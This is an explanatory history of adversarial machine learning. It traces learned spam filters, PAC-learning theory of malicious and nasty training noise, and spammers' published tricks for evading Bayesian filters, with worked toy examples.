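# The history of adversarial machine learning, from corrupted training data and spam filters to deep networks

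## How a learned spam filter works, and what it assumes about its data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems whose training data or inputs someone deliberately alters to make them err. Theorists posed the problem in the 1980s. Spammers made it a practical one in the early 2000s, when e-mail filters came to depend on learning, and researchers later met it again in neural networks that classify images. The spam filter is the easiest of these systems to understand completely, since five words and five numbers are enough to build one.

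A learned filter sorts mail into spam and legitimate mail, known as ham, using rules estimated from examples. These examples, called the training set, are messages that someone has already labelled "spam" or "ham". The filter measures properties of each message, called features, such as whether the word "free" occurs in the text. From the features and labels, it estimates a classifier, a rule that can label any new message. The developer then runs the classifier on test data, which are labelled messages not used in training, and counts its mistakes. A false positive is ham that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is spam that it lets through.

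### From hand-written rules to learned filters

In the 1990s, many commercial spam filters relied on rules that users wrote by hand. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research argued that users had to keep repairing these rules as junk mail changed, and that a logical rule gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. They trained a filter instead. They turned each message into a list of features: the words in it, about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and some 20 other properties, including the sender's type of domain and the time of arrival (most junk came at night). They then kept the 500 features that were most informative about whether a message was junk.

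They trained this filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. With words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it marked as junk was junk. With all the features, the two figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. These messages came from saved mail folders from which the owners had already deleted much of their legitimate mail, so the group also ran a more realistic trial. They trained on one user's 2,593 messages from the previous year and tested on everything that reached the same user in the following week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly marked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment.

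Four years passed before the method caught on. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending six months writing rules by hand. A single rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent were very hard to catch. He then counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others and computed, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, he combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5 and treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9. He reported that fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 got through, with no false positives.

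Graham learned of the earlier research only after publishing his essay. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credits two papers from the same 1998 conference, one by Sahami and colleagues and the other by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin. Pantel and Lin's filter caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham attributed their weaker result partly to a training set of only 626 messages and partly to ignoring the message headers. By then he had seen five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages. His figures come from his own mailbox alone, and he did not trust the false positive rate because the sample was small and some messages were hard to classify.

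Other programmers took up the idea within weeks. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) dates the start of SpamBayes, a free filter by Tim Peters and other developers of the Python language, to 19 August 2002. Its developers soon replaced Graham's method of combining word probabilities with Gary Robinson's, which allowed the filter to label a message "unsure" if it resembled both spam and legitimate mail, or neither. CRM114, by Bill Yerazunis, used phrases of up to five words as features. In *Better than Human*, an e-mail that Graham reprinted, Yerazunis (2002) reported three errors in 2,374 messages over two weeks.

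SpamAssassin already had several hundred hand-written rules when version 2.50 added a learned part in February 2003. Mason (2003) credited Graham, Robinson and the SpamBayes project in the announcement, *SpamAssassin 2.50 released!*. The learned part could not flag a message by itself, because it could contribute at most 4.3 of the 5 points needed to count as spam, according to *SpamAssassin 2.50* (2003), a review on the Linux news site LWN.net. The reviewer ran 5,000 messages through the program, which flagged 3,935 as spam before training and 4,139 after.

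### Naive Bayes as a linear classifier

These filters owe the name "Bayesian" to Bayes' theorem, a rule for turning a probability round. A developer can count how often "free" occurs in spam, but the recipient wants to know how likely a message containing "free" is to be spam. Write x for the features of a message. The theorem then gives the odds of spam against ham:

P(spam | x) / P(ham | x) = (P(spam) / P(ham)) × (P(x | spam) / P(x | ham))

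The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the ratio of spam to ham in the mail as a whole. The second is the probability of this message among spam divided by its probability among ham. A program can't estimate these two probabilities by counting copies of the message, because almost every message is unique. Naive Bayes therefore makes the strong simplifying assumption that, within spam and within ham, every feature occurs independently of every other. The probability of a whole message is then the product of the probabilities of its features, each of which a program can estimate by counting.

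Sahami and colleagues left their filter in the form of a product. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log odds of spam = log (P(spam) / P(ham)) + Σ log (P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham))

Each feature xᵢ now adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever else the message contains. A classifier that sums one weight per feature and compares the total with a threshold is called a linear classifier. Naive Bayes is one of several ways to choose the weights.

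In an invented example, a filter learns from 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages and considers only five words. A word's weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its rate in spam to its rate in ham, so each additional point doubles the odds that a message is spam.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Ham messages containing it | Spam rate ÷ ham rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 80 | 10 | 8 | +3 |
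| free | 160 | 40 | 4 | +2 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 40 | 1/2 | −1 |
| meeting | 10 | 40 | 1/4 | −2 |
| thesis | 5 | 40 | 1/8 | −3 |

Spam and ham are equally common here, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and add nothing to the score (the logarithm of 1 is 0). The filter adds up the weights of the words that are present and labels the message spam if the total is above 0 and ham otherwise. "Free refinance" scores +5, which corresponds to odds of 32 to 1, or a 97% probability of spam. A colleague's note about free lunch after the meeting on Tuesday scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the filter labels it ham.

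The filter also makes mistakes when no one is trying to fool it. A message from a brother who wants to refinance and will call on Tuesday scores +2, a false positive, and a bulk advertisement for free thesis binding scores −1, a false negative. Graham encountered false negatives in practice when companies in Bulgaria sent him unsolicited offers of contract programming. These got through because he was a programmer and his legitimate mail used many of the same words.

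The example leaves out two complications. With yes-or-no features, full naive Bayes also counts absent words, since a message without "free" is slightly more likely to be ham. For rare words the effect is small. In a message with none of the five words, the omitted terms would total −0.17. The filter would still be linear if they were included. A word that has never occurred in ham is a bigger problem, because its weight would be infinite. Graham avoided this by keeping every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

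The independence assumption is false for language, and it usually makes the filter overconfident. Suppose that every training message containing "refinance" also contained "free". The two words together would then have occurred in 80 spam and 10 ham messages, so the true odds would be 8 to 1. The filter still adds both weights and arrives at 32 to 1. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* describes this effect in real mail. The formatting codes of web-style messages occur together, so a legitimate message with one such code usually had several, and each counted against it. Under Graham's scheme, some ham also scored close to 100 on a scale where 100 meant certain spam. A filter can still sort most mail correctly, because sorting depends only on which side of the threshold a total falls, but its probabilities are less reliable.

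The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If losing a legitimate message is k times as bad as receiving a spam, the filter should mark a message as spam only when the odds exceed k to 1. The example's threshold of 0 treats both errors as equally bad, which few users would accept. Graham thought false positives were an order of magnitude worse for most people. Sahami and colleagues required a probability above 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, which is a total of almost 10 on the example's scale. Graham required only 0.9, a total of about 3.2, but he also counted every occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice, which takes 1 point off each weight. If each word occurs once per message, "free refinance" would total +3 under his rules, just low enough to get through.

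### The assumption that new mail resembles old mail

The weights in the table are based on 2,000 messages that have already arrived. Expecting them to work on the next message requires a further assumption, which most of the theory of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) shares. The assumption is that all messages, whether in the training set, in the test data or arriving later, are drawn with their labels from the same probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible labelled message turning up. The draws are assumed to be independent, so one message gives no hint of the next, and the distribution is assumed never to change.

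This assumption lets us calculate how far to trust the counts. The ten ham messages with "refinance" could easily have been seven or thirteen in another sample of 1,000, which would put the word's weight anywhere between about +2.6 and +3.5. A larger training set would narrow the range. The assumption also lets us use test results, which otherwise describe only the messages tested, to forecast later performance. The filter of Sahami and colleagues missed 9 of 45 junk messages in its week of real use in the 1990s, a rate of 20%. If those 45 were independent draws, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and the user can expect the filter to keep missing about a fifth of the junk.

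Real mail departs from the assumption even when nobody intends it to. Spam arrives in batches of near-copies, so a thousand messages may hold far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Training sets can also come from the wrong place, as the saved folders did. Several users of SpamBayes trained it on current spam and old legitimate mail, and the program quickly learned to treat a date in 2001 as a sign that a message was legitimate. Such a filter would have looked excellent if tested on the same collection. Senders also change their habits. Two of Graham's false positives were newsletters from companies that had switched to commercial bulk mailers in January 2003, after which their messages looked much more like spam.

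Developers can reduce these problems by taking spam and ham from the same sources, testing on messages sent after the training messages, as Sahami and colleagues did, and retraining when the mail changes. These ordinary remedies work fairly well as long as the mail changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as a shop moving to a new mailing service.

Spammers may change their messages in response to a filter. Graham argued against treating spam filtering as plain text classification partly because errors come not only from random variation but also from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". Spammers have a financial motive to do this. The lowest price Graham knew of in 2002 was about $200 for a million messages, and he calculated that a filter stopping 95% of them would multiply the cost of reaching a given audience by twenty. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam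 Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) likewise attributes the rapid change in spam's topics and vocabulary to spammers' attempts to get past filters. The distribution of future mail therefore depends on the filter itself, and even a careful test on last month's messages measures performance against senders who had not yet responded to it.

Such an opponent can interfere with the training data or with the message the filter has to classify. A filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives takes some of its examples from strangers, and in some programs no person checks them. By default, SpamAssassin 2.50 learned automatically from incoming mail, taking messages that scored below −2 as examples of ham and those above 15 as examples of spam. Interfering with the training data is called poisoning, and it changes the counts in the table and therefore the weights. In the other kind of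 attack, called evasion, the weights stay the same, but the sender, who writes the whole message, changes which of them the filter adds up.

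## Malicious errors in training data: learning theory from 1985 to 2002

About a decade before Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on junk mail, theorists had worked out how much damage false training data can do. They used a model of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In 1985 Valiant added an adversary that can poison the training data but cannot attempt evasion.

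### Probably approximately correct learning

In the PAC model, a fixed rule, called the target, determines the correct label of every example. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the target, but not which rule is the target. It receives labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution and must produce its own rule, called the hypothesis. The hypothesis must be approximately correct, meaning that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution with probability below some tolerance ε. Because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, the learner only has to succeed probably, meaning with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do so for every target in the class and every distribution.

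In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) illustrated the idea with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and notes who was smuggling. If a rule that is right 80% of the time is good enough, ε is 0.2. If the customs service wants to be 98% sure that one training period will produce such a rule, δ is 0.02.

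When the class contains a finite number N of rules, a simple method works: collect enough examples and output any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

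m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

If spam is exactly the mail that meets some list of conditions, each requiring one of the example filter's five words to be present or absent, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules, because each word can be required, forbidden or ignored. A sample of 85 messages is then enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 500 words, the number of rules has 239 digits, but about 5,500 messages are enough, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

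The method depends on error-free data. A single mislabelled message may leave no rule in the class that agrees with every example, or it may eliminate the target rule while a bad rule still fits.

### Random errors in the labels

Angluin and Laird asked what happens when some training labels are wrong. In their model of random label noise, the examples come from the right distribution, but each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability η. This rate must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information.

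Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. A rule with true error d disagrees with an example if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. The probability of this is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The target has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the examples, and every other rule disagrees with more, in proportion to its error. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the target disagrees with 40% of the examples and a rule with an error of 10% disagrees with 42%. A large enough sample can distinguish the two. For the 243 rules above, Angluin and Laird's bound is about 46,000 messages instead of 85, a large but feasible number. The learner does not need to know the noise rate beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules estimates it.

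The same arithmetic applies to word counts. In the example filter's training set, "refinance" occurs in 80 spam and 10 ham messages. If someone reverses 10% of the labels at random, the expected counts become 73 and 17, and the word's weight falls from +3 to about +2.1. The difference between the counts shrinks from 70 to 56, a factor of 1 − 2η, so a developer who knows the noise rate can recover the original numbers. Kearns (1998) showed more generally that any efficient learner that relies only on estimated proportions, not individual examples, can be adapted to random label noise at any rate below 1/2.

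Random noise is this mild because it affects every kind of message at the same rate. Someone who could choose the errors would concentrate them. Reversing labels at random removes the evidence about "refinance" only when half the labels are wrong. But adding 70 messages that contain the word and are falsely labelled ham, about 3% of the enlarged training set, reduces the word's weight to about +0.1.

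### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), Valiant let an adversary choose the errors. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives a genuine one with probability 1 − η and anything the adversary likes with probability η. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (presented in 1988, published in a journal in 1993), Kearns and Li worked out how high η can be before learning becomes impossible.

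Kearns and Li's adversary knows the target, the distributions, the error rate and the learner's internal state, and he has unlimited computing power. He controls a random subset of the examples. He can give an example the wrong label, as happens with random noise, but he can also invent an example that would never occur naturally. Kearns and Li first assumed that he could not foresee the learner's random choices or the genuine examples still to come, then showed that their results hold even if he can.

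In this version of the model, the learner can request a spam example or a ham example, and the adversary may answer a request for spam with a message that is actually ham. The learner's hypothesis must still mislabel less than a fraction ε of each class, measured on uncorrupted mail rather than the training mixture.

Valiant had suspected that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li confirmed this by proving that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the rate of malicious errors is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Their proof constructs two different targets and an adversary for each, so that the learner receives the same data in both cases. They named this technique the method of induced distributions, after the mixture of genuine and false examples that the learner receives.

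### Why no learner can pass the limit

The proof needs two targets and four messages, and we can build them from the example filter's vocabulary. Under target A, a message is spam if it contains "refinance", and under target B, it is spam if it contains "free". A message with both words is spam under both targets, and a message with neither is ham under both. A message with "refinance" but not "free" is spam only under A, and a message with "free" but not "refinance" is spam only under B.

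The disputed messages are rare. Under A, genuine spam contains both words with probability 1 − ε and "refinance" but not "free" with probability ε, while genuine ham contains neither word with probability 1 − ε and "free" but not "refinance" with probability ε. Under B, the two words are swapped.

If A is the target, the adversary answers requests for spam with "free" alone, whenever chance lets him, and requests for ham with "refinance" alone. If B is the target, he does the reverse. A learner that asks for spam under A then receives:

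- "refinance" alone with probability (1 − η)ε
- both words with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- "free" alone with probability η

Under B, the first and last of these probabilities are swapped. The two lists are therefore identical if η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). The same calculation applies to requests for ham.

For ε = 0.1, the critical rate is 1/11. The requests for spam then look like this:

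| Message | Genuine spam under A | What the learner receives under A | Genuine spam under B | What the learner receives under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refinance" alone | 1/10 | 1/11 | 0 | 1/11 |
| both words | 9/10 | 9/11 | 9/10 | 9/11 |
| "free" alone | 0 | 1/11 | 1/10 | 1/11 |

The learner must still decide how to label "refinance" alone. Choosing ham misses a tenth of the spam if A is the target, and choosing spam loses a tenth of the ham if B is the target. Either error equals ε, and success requires an error below ε. Because the data are the same under both targets, the learner chooses each label with the same probability under both, so it must fail at least half the time under one of them. More data or faster computers make no difference. The argument also covers an adversary who controls more than 1/11 of the examples, because he can behave honestly some of the time and bring the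 effective rate down to 1/11.

Random label noise at the same rate would not hide which target was true. A request for spam would return a randomly chosen ham message one time in eleven. Under A, "refinance" alone would still make up 1/11 of the replies, but "free" alone would make up only 1/110, because it is rare among ham. Under B the proportions would be reversed, so a modest sample would identify the true target.

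The theorem applies to any class containing two rules that divide four examples in this way, and nearly every class of practical interest contains such a pair. It also implies that an adversary who controls a fraction η of the examples can force an error of at least η/(1 − η), or about 11.1% when η is 10%.

Kearns and Li wrongly claimed that their results also held for hypotheses that toss coins. In the example above, a hypothesis that tosses a fair coin whenever it sees one of the two disputed messages has an error of only 5% under either target. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with proving in 1999 that the true minimum for such hypotheses is half the old one, or ½ × η/(1 − η). Their learner came close to this minimum only with a sample larger than the set of all possible examples. With a sample of reasonable size, it reached 6/7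 of the old minimum. Blanc closed the gap with a learner whose sample size grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Even with coin tossing, the minimum error rises with the adversary's share of the data.

### Learning below the limit

Kearns and Li showed that at lower rates of corruption, whenever η is below ε/4, the learner can again succeed by looking for a rule with few disagreements. The target disagrees only with false examples, so its expected rate of disagreement is below ε/4. A rule that mislabels a fraction ε or more of genuine spam or ham disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of the corresponding examples, whatever false examples the adversary supplies. Any rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of each kind is therefore good enough. For ε = 0.1 and the 243 rules, their bound requires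 about 2,200 spam and 2,200 ham messages.

In principle, then, a learner can tolerate malicious errors at a rate within a constant factor of the limit. But searching through every rule in a large class takes too long, and only some classes are known to have faster methods. For example, if the target depends only on how many of the listed words a message contains, the learner can count the spam and ham examples for each number of words and choose the majority label. This method tolerates error rates up to ε/8.

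Lists of required words are harder to learn. If spam is exactly the mail that contains every word on some unknown list, then every ham message lacks at least one listed word. Each candidate word therefore "covers" the ham messages that lack it, and the chosen words must together cover all the ham. Each word also has a weight, which is the share of spam that lacks it and would get through. Finding the words that cover all the ham with the lowest total weight is the set cover problem, a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation with no known fast exact method. The greedy method repeatedly takes the word with the lowest weight per newly covered message, and its total weight can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of messages.

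Kearns and Li proved that learning with malicious errors and set cover are linked in both directions. They used a version of the greedy method for set cover to build a fast learner for short lists. The error rate it tolerates depends mainly on the number of words in the list and only slightly on the size of the vocabulary. Conversely, any fast learner that outputs such lists and tolerates malicious errors at a rate of ε/r would yield a set cover method with a cost within a factor of 2r of the minimum. A fast learner of this kind that tolerated errors at close to the maximum possible rate would therefore have been a breakthrough on set cover, an old problem. Kearns and Li took this as a sign that fast learners may tolerate far less corruption than slow ones.

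They also had a general method for protecting an existing learner that needs s examples. The method runs the learner on many separate samples, in the hope that one contains no false examples, and then tests all the resulting hypotheses on further examples to identify a good one. With s = 500 and an error rate of ln(s)/s, or about 1.2%, a typical sample contains six false examples, but about one in 520 contains none.

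A learner that sees only one kind of example tolerates much less malicious error. Assume again that spam must contain certain words, and that the learner receives only spam. Suppose there are five possible targets, each requiring a different one of the example filter's five words, and five messages, each missing a different one of those words and containing the other four. Whatever the target, four of these messages are spam and one is ham. Suppose also that a genuine spam message is each of the four with probability ε/4 and otherwise contains all five words. The adversary only has to supply the fifth message as often as each of the four occurs to keep the learner from telling which of the five is false. If the learner classifies all five as spam, it misclassifies the false one, and that message could make up all of the recipient's ham.

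With n words, the adversary needs an error rate of less than ε/(n − 1). For 500 features, the number that Sahami and colleagues kept, and ε = 0.1, that is about one false example in 5,000. Valiant's learner for such rules used only positive examples, and Kearns and Li's bound shows that no other positive-only learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The bound applies even to random label noise when the learner sees only one kind of example. A filter's developer can therefore use a collection of ham to protect against errors in the spam collection as well as to describe legitimate mail.

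### An adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt

In Valiant's model, chance decides which examples the adversary controls. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lets the adversary choose them. This "nasty" adversary sees the whole sample before replacing examples of his choice with his own. The number he may replace is random, with an average of η times the sample size. He is like someone with access to a stored collection of training mail, whereas Valiant's malicious adversary can only send mail to be added to it.

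The ability to remove examples roughly doubles the damage. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner with a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η, and that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements comes arbitrarily close to this. Blanc explains the lower limit through two targets that disagree about a single message. If this message makes up 20% of all mail and the adversary controls 10% of the sample, he can reverse the label on half its copies. The learner then sees the message labelled spam and ham equally often whichever target is true, and either label it picks will be wrong for 20% of mail under one of the targets. A malicious adversary with the same 10% can only add contradictory copies, not remove honest ones, so he can balance the labels only on a message that makes up at most 11.1% of genuine mail.

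The following table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee for all distributions when 10% of the data are corrupt and the sample can be arbitrarily large. The coin-tossing figures for malicious and nasty noise come from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and from Blanc.

| Kind of noise | Deterministic hypothesis | Hypothesis that may toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
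| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | 20% | 15% |

If the learner knows the distribution of unlabelled examples, or has a trustworthy sample of them, coin tossing lowers the figure for nasty noise to 10%. Blanc also objects that the older lower bounds depend on one constantly recurring message, whose correct label a practical system could memorise. Without such frequent examples, a learner can turn a coin-tossing hypothesis into a deterministic one with about the same error. Blanc's objection is weaker for spam, which arrives in large batches of near-copies.

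These figures ignore computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether some classes can be learned quickly under malicious noise but not under nasty noise. They found that it depends on whether the learner must succeed for every distribution.

If the learner must work for every distribution, the nasty adversary gains little. Removing honest examples has the same effect as changing the distribution of honest mail, and a learner that works for every distribution also works for the changed one. Reading the whole sample before acting also helps the adversary little, although proving this took most of the work. A fast learner for malicious noise can therefore be converted into a fast learner for nasty noise at the same rate. In his later paper, Blanc describes the guarantee as an increase in error from τ to about τ(1 −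 η) + η, where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 10%, this takes an error of 11.1% to 20%. Blanc and colleagues' earlier informal statement that the error grows by only 1% cannot be exact, since a learner with an error of 11.1% would then beat the 20% limit.

If the learner has to succeed only for one known distribution, the difference between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most of cryptography rests), Blanc and colleagues construct classes that a fast learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, while nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every fast learner below 51% accuracy. The labels in these classes contain a secret key in encoded form, and the rest of the target looks random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can attack a bit of the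 key only by adding an example that contradicts it. The learner then sees both versions and can detect the tampering, so it can treat the bit as missing, and the code tolerates many missing bits. A nasty adversary can replace the bit without leaving a trace. The codewords contain so few ones that this adversary can turn them all into zeros, making every key look the same.

Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that these classes are artificial, and they looked for conditions under which the gap narrows. It shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions, whose output never changes when the same example is added once with each label. A malicious adversary can then cancel an honest example by adding the same example with the opposite label, but he needs a second false example to replace it. Naive Bayes is not such a learner. Adding one message with "refinance" to both the spam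 and the ham changes the counts from 80 and 10 to 81 and 11, and the ratio falls from 8 to about 7.4.

### Whether the adversary was an attacker

Research on malicious errors in training data began well before anyone studied how spammers respond to learned filters. It is therefore an obvious candidate for the origin of adversarial machine learning, though researchers dispute when the field began. The research was motivated by other concerns. Kearns and Li gave three examples of possible sources of error: a teacher who occasionally makes mistakes while training an expert system, unreliable equipment that transmits the examples, and hardware faults. They welcomed the result that the adversary gains nothing from foresight because it allowed their model to cover bursts of errors from malfunctioning transmission equipment.

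They introduced an adversary to keep their assumptions consistent. The PAC model assumes nothing about the distribution of examples, and they did not want to add convenient assumptions about the errors. A guarantee against the worst possible errors covers faulty hardware without a description of how it fails. Angluin and Laird came closer to a human opponent with their example of smugglers, who have every reason to learn what customs officials look for but never adapt. In one of the example's sources of error, officials wrongly arrest a traveller because someone else has hidden contraband in his luggage, and Angluin and Laird treated even this deliberate act as random noise.

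A worst-case adversary does not describe a spammer well. He pays nothing for his messages, has no product to sell, and has powers that a spammer may lack. In the proof of the ε/(1 + ε) limit, he succeeds by returning ham when the learner requests spam and spam when it requests ham. A spammer can write any message he likes, but he cannot carry out this attack if the recipient labels every message correctly. The limit also does not predict the damage to any particular filter. It shows that for some distribution even the best learner fails, and a filter that does not use the best method could suffer much more from the same amount of bad data.

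Later researchers on deliberate tampering nonetheless found the model useful. Mahloujifar and co-authors (2018) credited Valiant with starting the study of adversarial noise, and cited Kearns and Li for the impossibility result and Bshouty and colleagues for the adversary with full knowledge of the data. They noted that Kearns and Li's proof relies on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution. Blanc and colleagues list several papers from 2018 to 2022 that connect malicious and nasty noise with data poisoning. This later work took from the theory a precise account of what an adversary knows and controls, and limits that apply to every learner. On this evidence, the study of poisoning grew directly out of the theory, although its developers were not trying to defend a system against attack.

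The malicious error model has no comparable link to evasion. In the PAC model, the test examples come from the same distribution as the genuine training examples, and the adversary cannot change them. Kearns and Li pointed out that this makes the learner's task easier, because it can safely ignore any example too rare to appear in training. Such an example is also rare in testing, so getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the error. A spammer, however, can choose a message that was too rare to appear in training and send it many times.

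## Getting spam past a filter by adding innocent words

Within a year of *A Plan for Spam*, spammers were writing messages designed to get past learned filters. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that these tricks were not working yet, as his filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. He saw only two ways to evade a Bayesian filter: adding good words or using fewer bad ones.

### Hiding bad words and outweighing them

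The simplest way to use fewer bad words is to misspell them. The example filter has a weight for "refinance" but none for "refin@nce", so the misspelling takes 3 points off the score. Spammers also learned to hide words from the filter by splitting them in ways that readers couldn't see. In the conference talk *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), John Graham-Cumming of the security company Sophos showed "Viagra" with invisible formatting comments between its letters in one example and an image of zero width splitting it in another.

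After a user has marked a few messages containing "refin@nce" as spam, the disguised spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because legitimate senders don't write it. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), wrote that most simple tricks failed because they leave traces that occur almost only in spam.

Spammers can instead keep the bad words and outweigh them with good words, which count as evidence that a message is legitimate. The table shows both methods applied to the example filter, which labels a message spam if its score is above 0.

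| Words in the message | Sum of weights | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| free refinance | 2 + 3 | +5 | spam |
| fr3e refin@nce | 0 + 0 | 0 | ham |
| free refinance umbrella granite | 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 | +5 | spam |
| free refinance thesis | 2 + 3 − 3 | +2 | spam |
| free refinance thesis meeting | 2 + 3 − 3 − 2 | 0 | ham |
| free refinance thesis meeting Tuesday | 2 + 3 − 3 − 2 − 1 | −1 | ham |

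Adding "thesis" and "meeting" is just enough to get the message through, and "Tuesday" adds a small margin. "Umbrella" and "granite" have no weight in this filter, so adding a thousand such words would leave the score at +5. A filter set to avoid more false positives is easier to evade. For example, at Graham's threshold, about 3.2 on this scale, "thesis" alone would get the message through.

Spammers could hide the good words from the reader. One favourite trick, which Graham-Cumming called "invisible ink", was to write them in white on a white background.

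A third method puts the sales pitch in a picture and leaves out the text. The example filter reads only words, so it gives the message a score of 0. Graham-Cumming's catalogue of tricks, *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003), included one such message, but image spam became prominent only two or three years later.

### Guessing the good words or learning them from feedback

Adding good words only works if the spammer knows which words are good. Graham had argued in December 2002 that a spammer could not know this, because the most innocent words in someone's mail are the names of friends and the terms they use at work, which differ for each recipient. In the example, "thesis" is a good word only because the filter's owner apparently works at a university.

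Graham-Cumming tested this argument on POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter he had written, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer adds words without any feedback from the filter, from active attacks, in which the spammer finds out which messages got through and uses this to choose better words.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports the results of a passive and an active attack. The passive attack added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered copies. For the active attack, Graham-Cumming sent himself 10,000 copies, each with different random words and a web bug, which is an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. Each fetch showed that a copy had arrived, and he then trained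 a second Bayesian filter on the words in that copy. This filter identified a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) listed some of these words: Berkshire, Marriott, wireless, touch and comment. They partly support Graham, since hardly anyone would have guessed them. One participant in the online discussion *spam classification breaker* speculated that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. But the experiment also refuted Graham's claim that spammers could not find such words.

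However, Stern, Mason and Shepherd pointed out in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004) that spammers had mailing lists with millions of addresses, so attacking each recipient this way would have taken trillions of messages. The method also failed if the mail program did not load remote images. Microsoft soon made Outlook Express block these images by default in mail from unknown senders, according to Atwood in *POPFile vs. POPFile*. Wittel and Wu thought the attack might still be worthwhile against a large organisation whose members all shared one filter.

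Spammers could also find personal words without feedback. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his e-mail address on the web. His filter rated about 40% of them as pure ham. A program that harvests addresses from web pages could also store the nearby words, so this attack would take far less effort than sending 10,000 messages per person. Another participant in the discussion had seen, though very rarely, an even simpler version in which spammers replied to the recipient's post on a public mailing list and attached the full text of that post.

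Some words are signs of legitimate mail for almost everyone. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could use such words against POPFile. POPFile scores a message using every word in it, while Graham's filter used only the fifteen words that most strongly indicated spam or legitimate mail.

### A disputed test of SpamBayes and CRM114

Wittel and Wu tested whether adding common English words would get spam past a filter better than adding random ones. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They took one spam message that both filters recognised, a short advertisement for spyware removal, and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of words. They drew the words first from a dictionary and then from a list of common English words,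 after removing some that were typical of spam.

CRM114 caught every version. Its features include phrases, and a random series of common words probably contains few phrases that occur in legitimate email. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam scores, and Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the random word sequences resembled sequences in earlier spam.

SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it labeled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure and none of them ham. With 100 words it labeled 943 ham, and with 200 it labeled all of them ham. Dictionary words had a weaker effect, and even with 400 added, SpamBayes labeled 858 versions ham. Adding the original advertisement to the training set helped only a little, as 735 of the versions with 100 common words still passed as ham. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 words were enough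 to get the message past SpamBayes, but this is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

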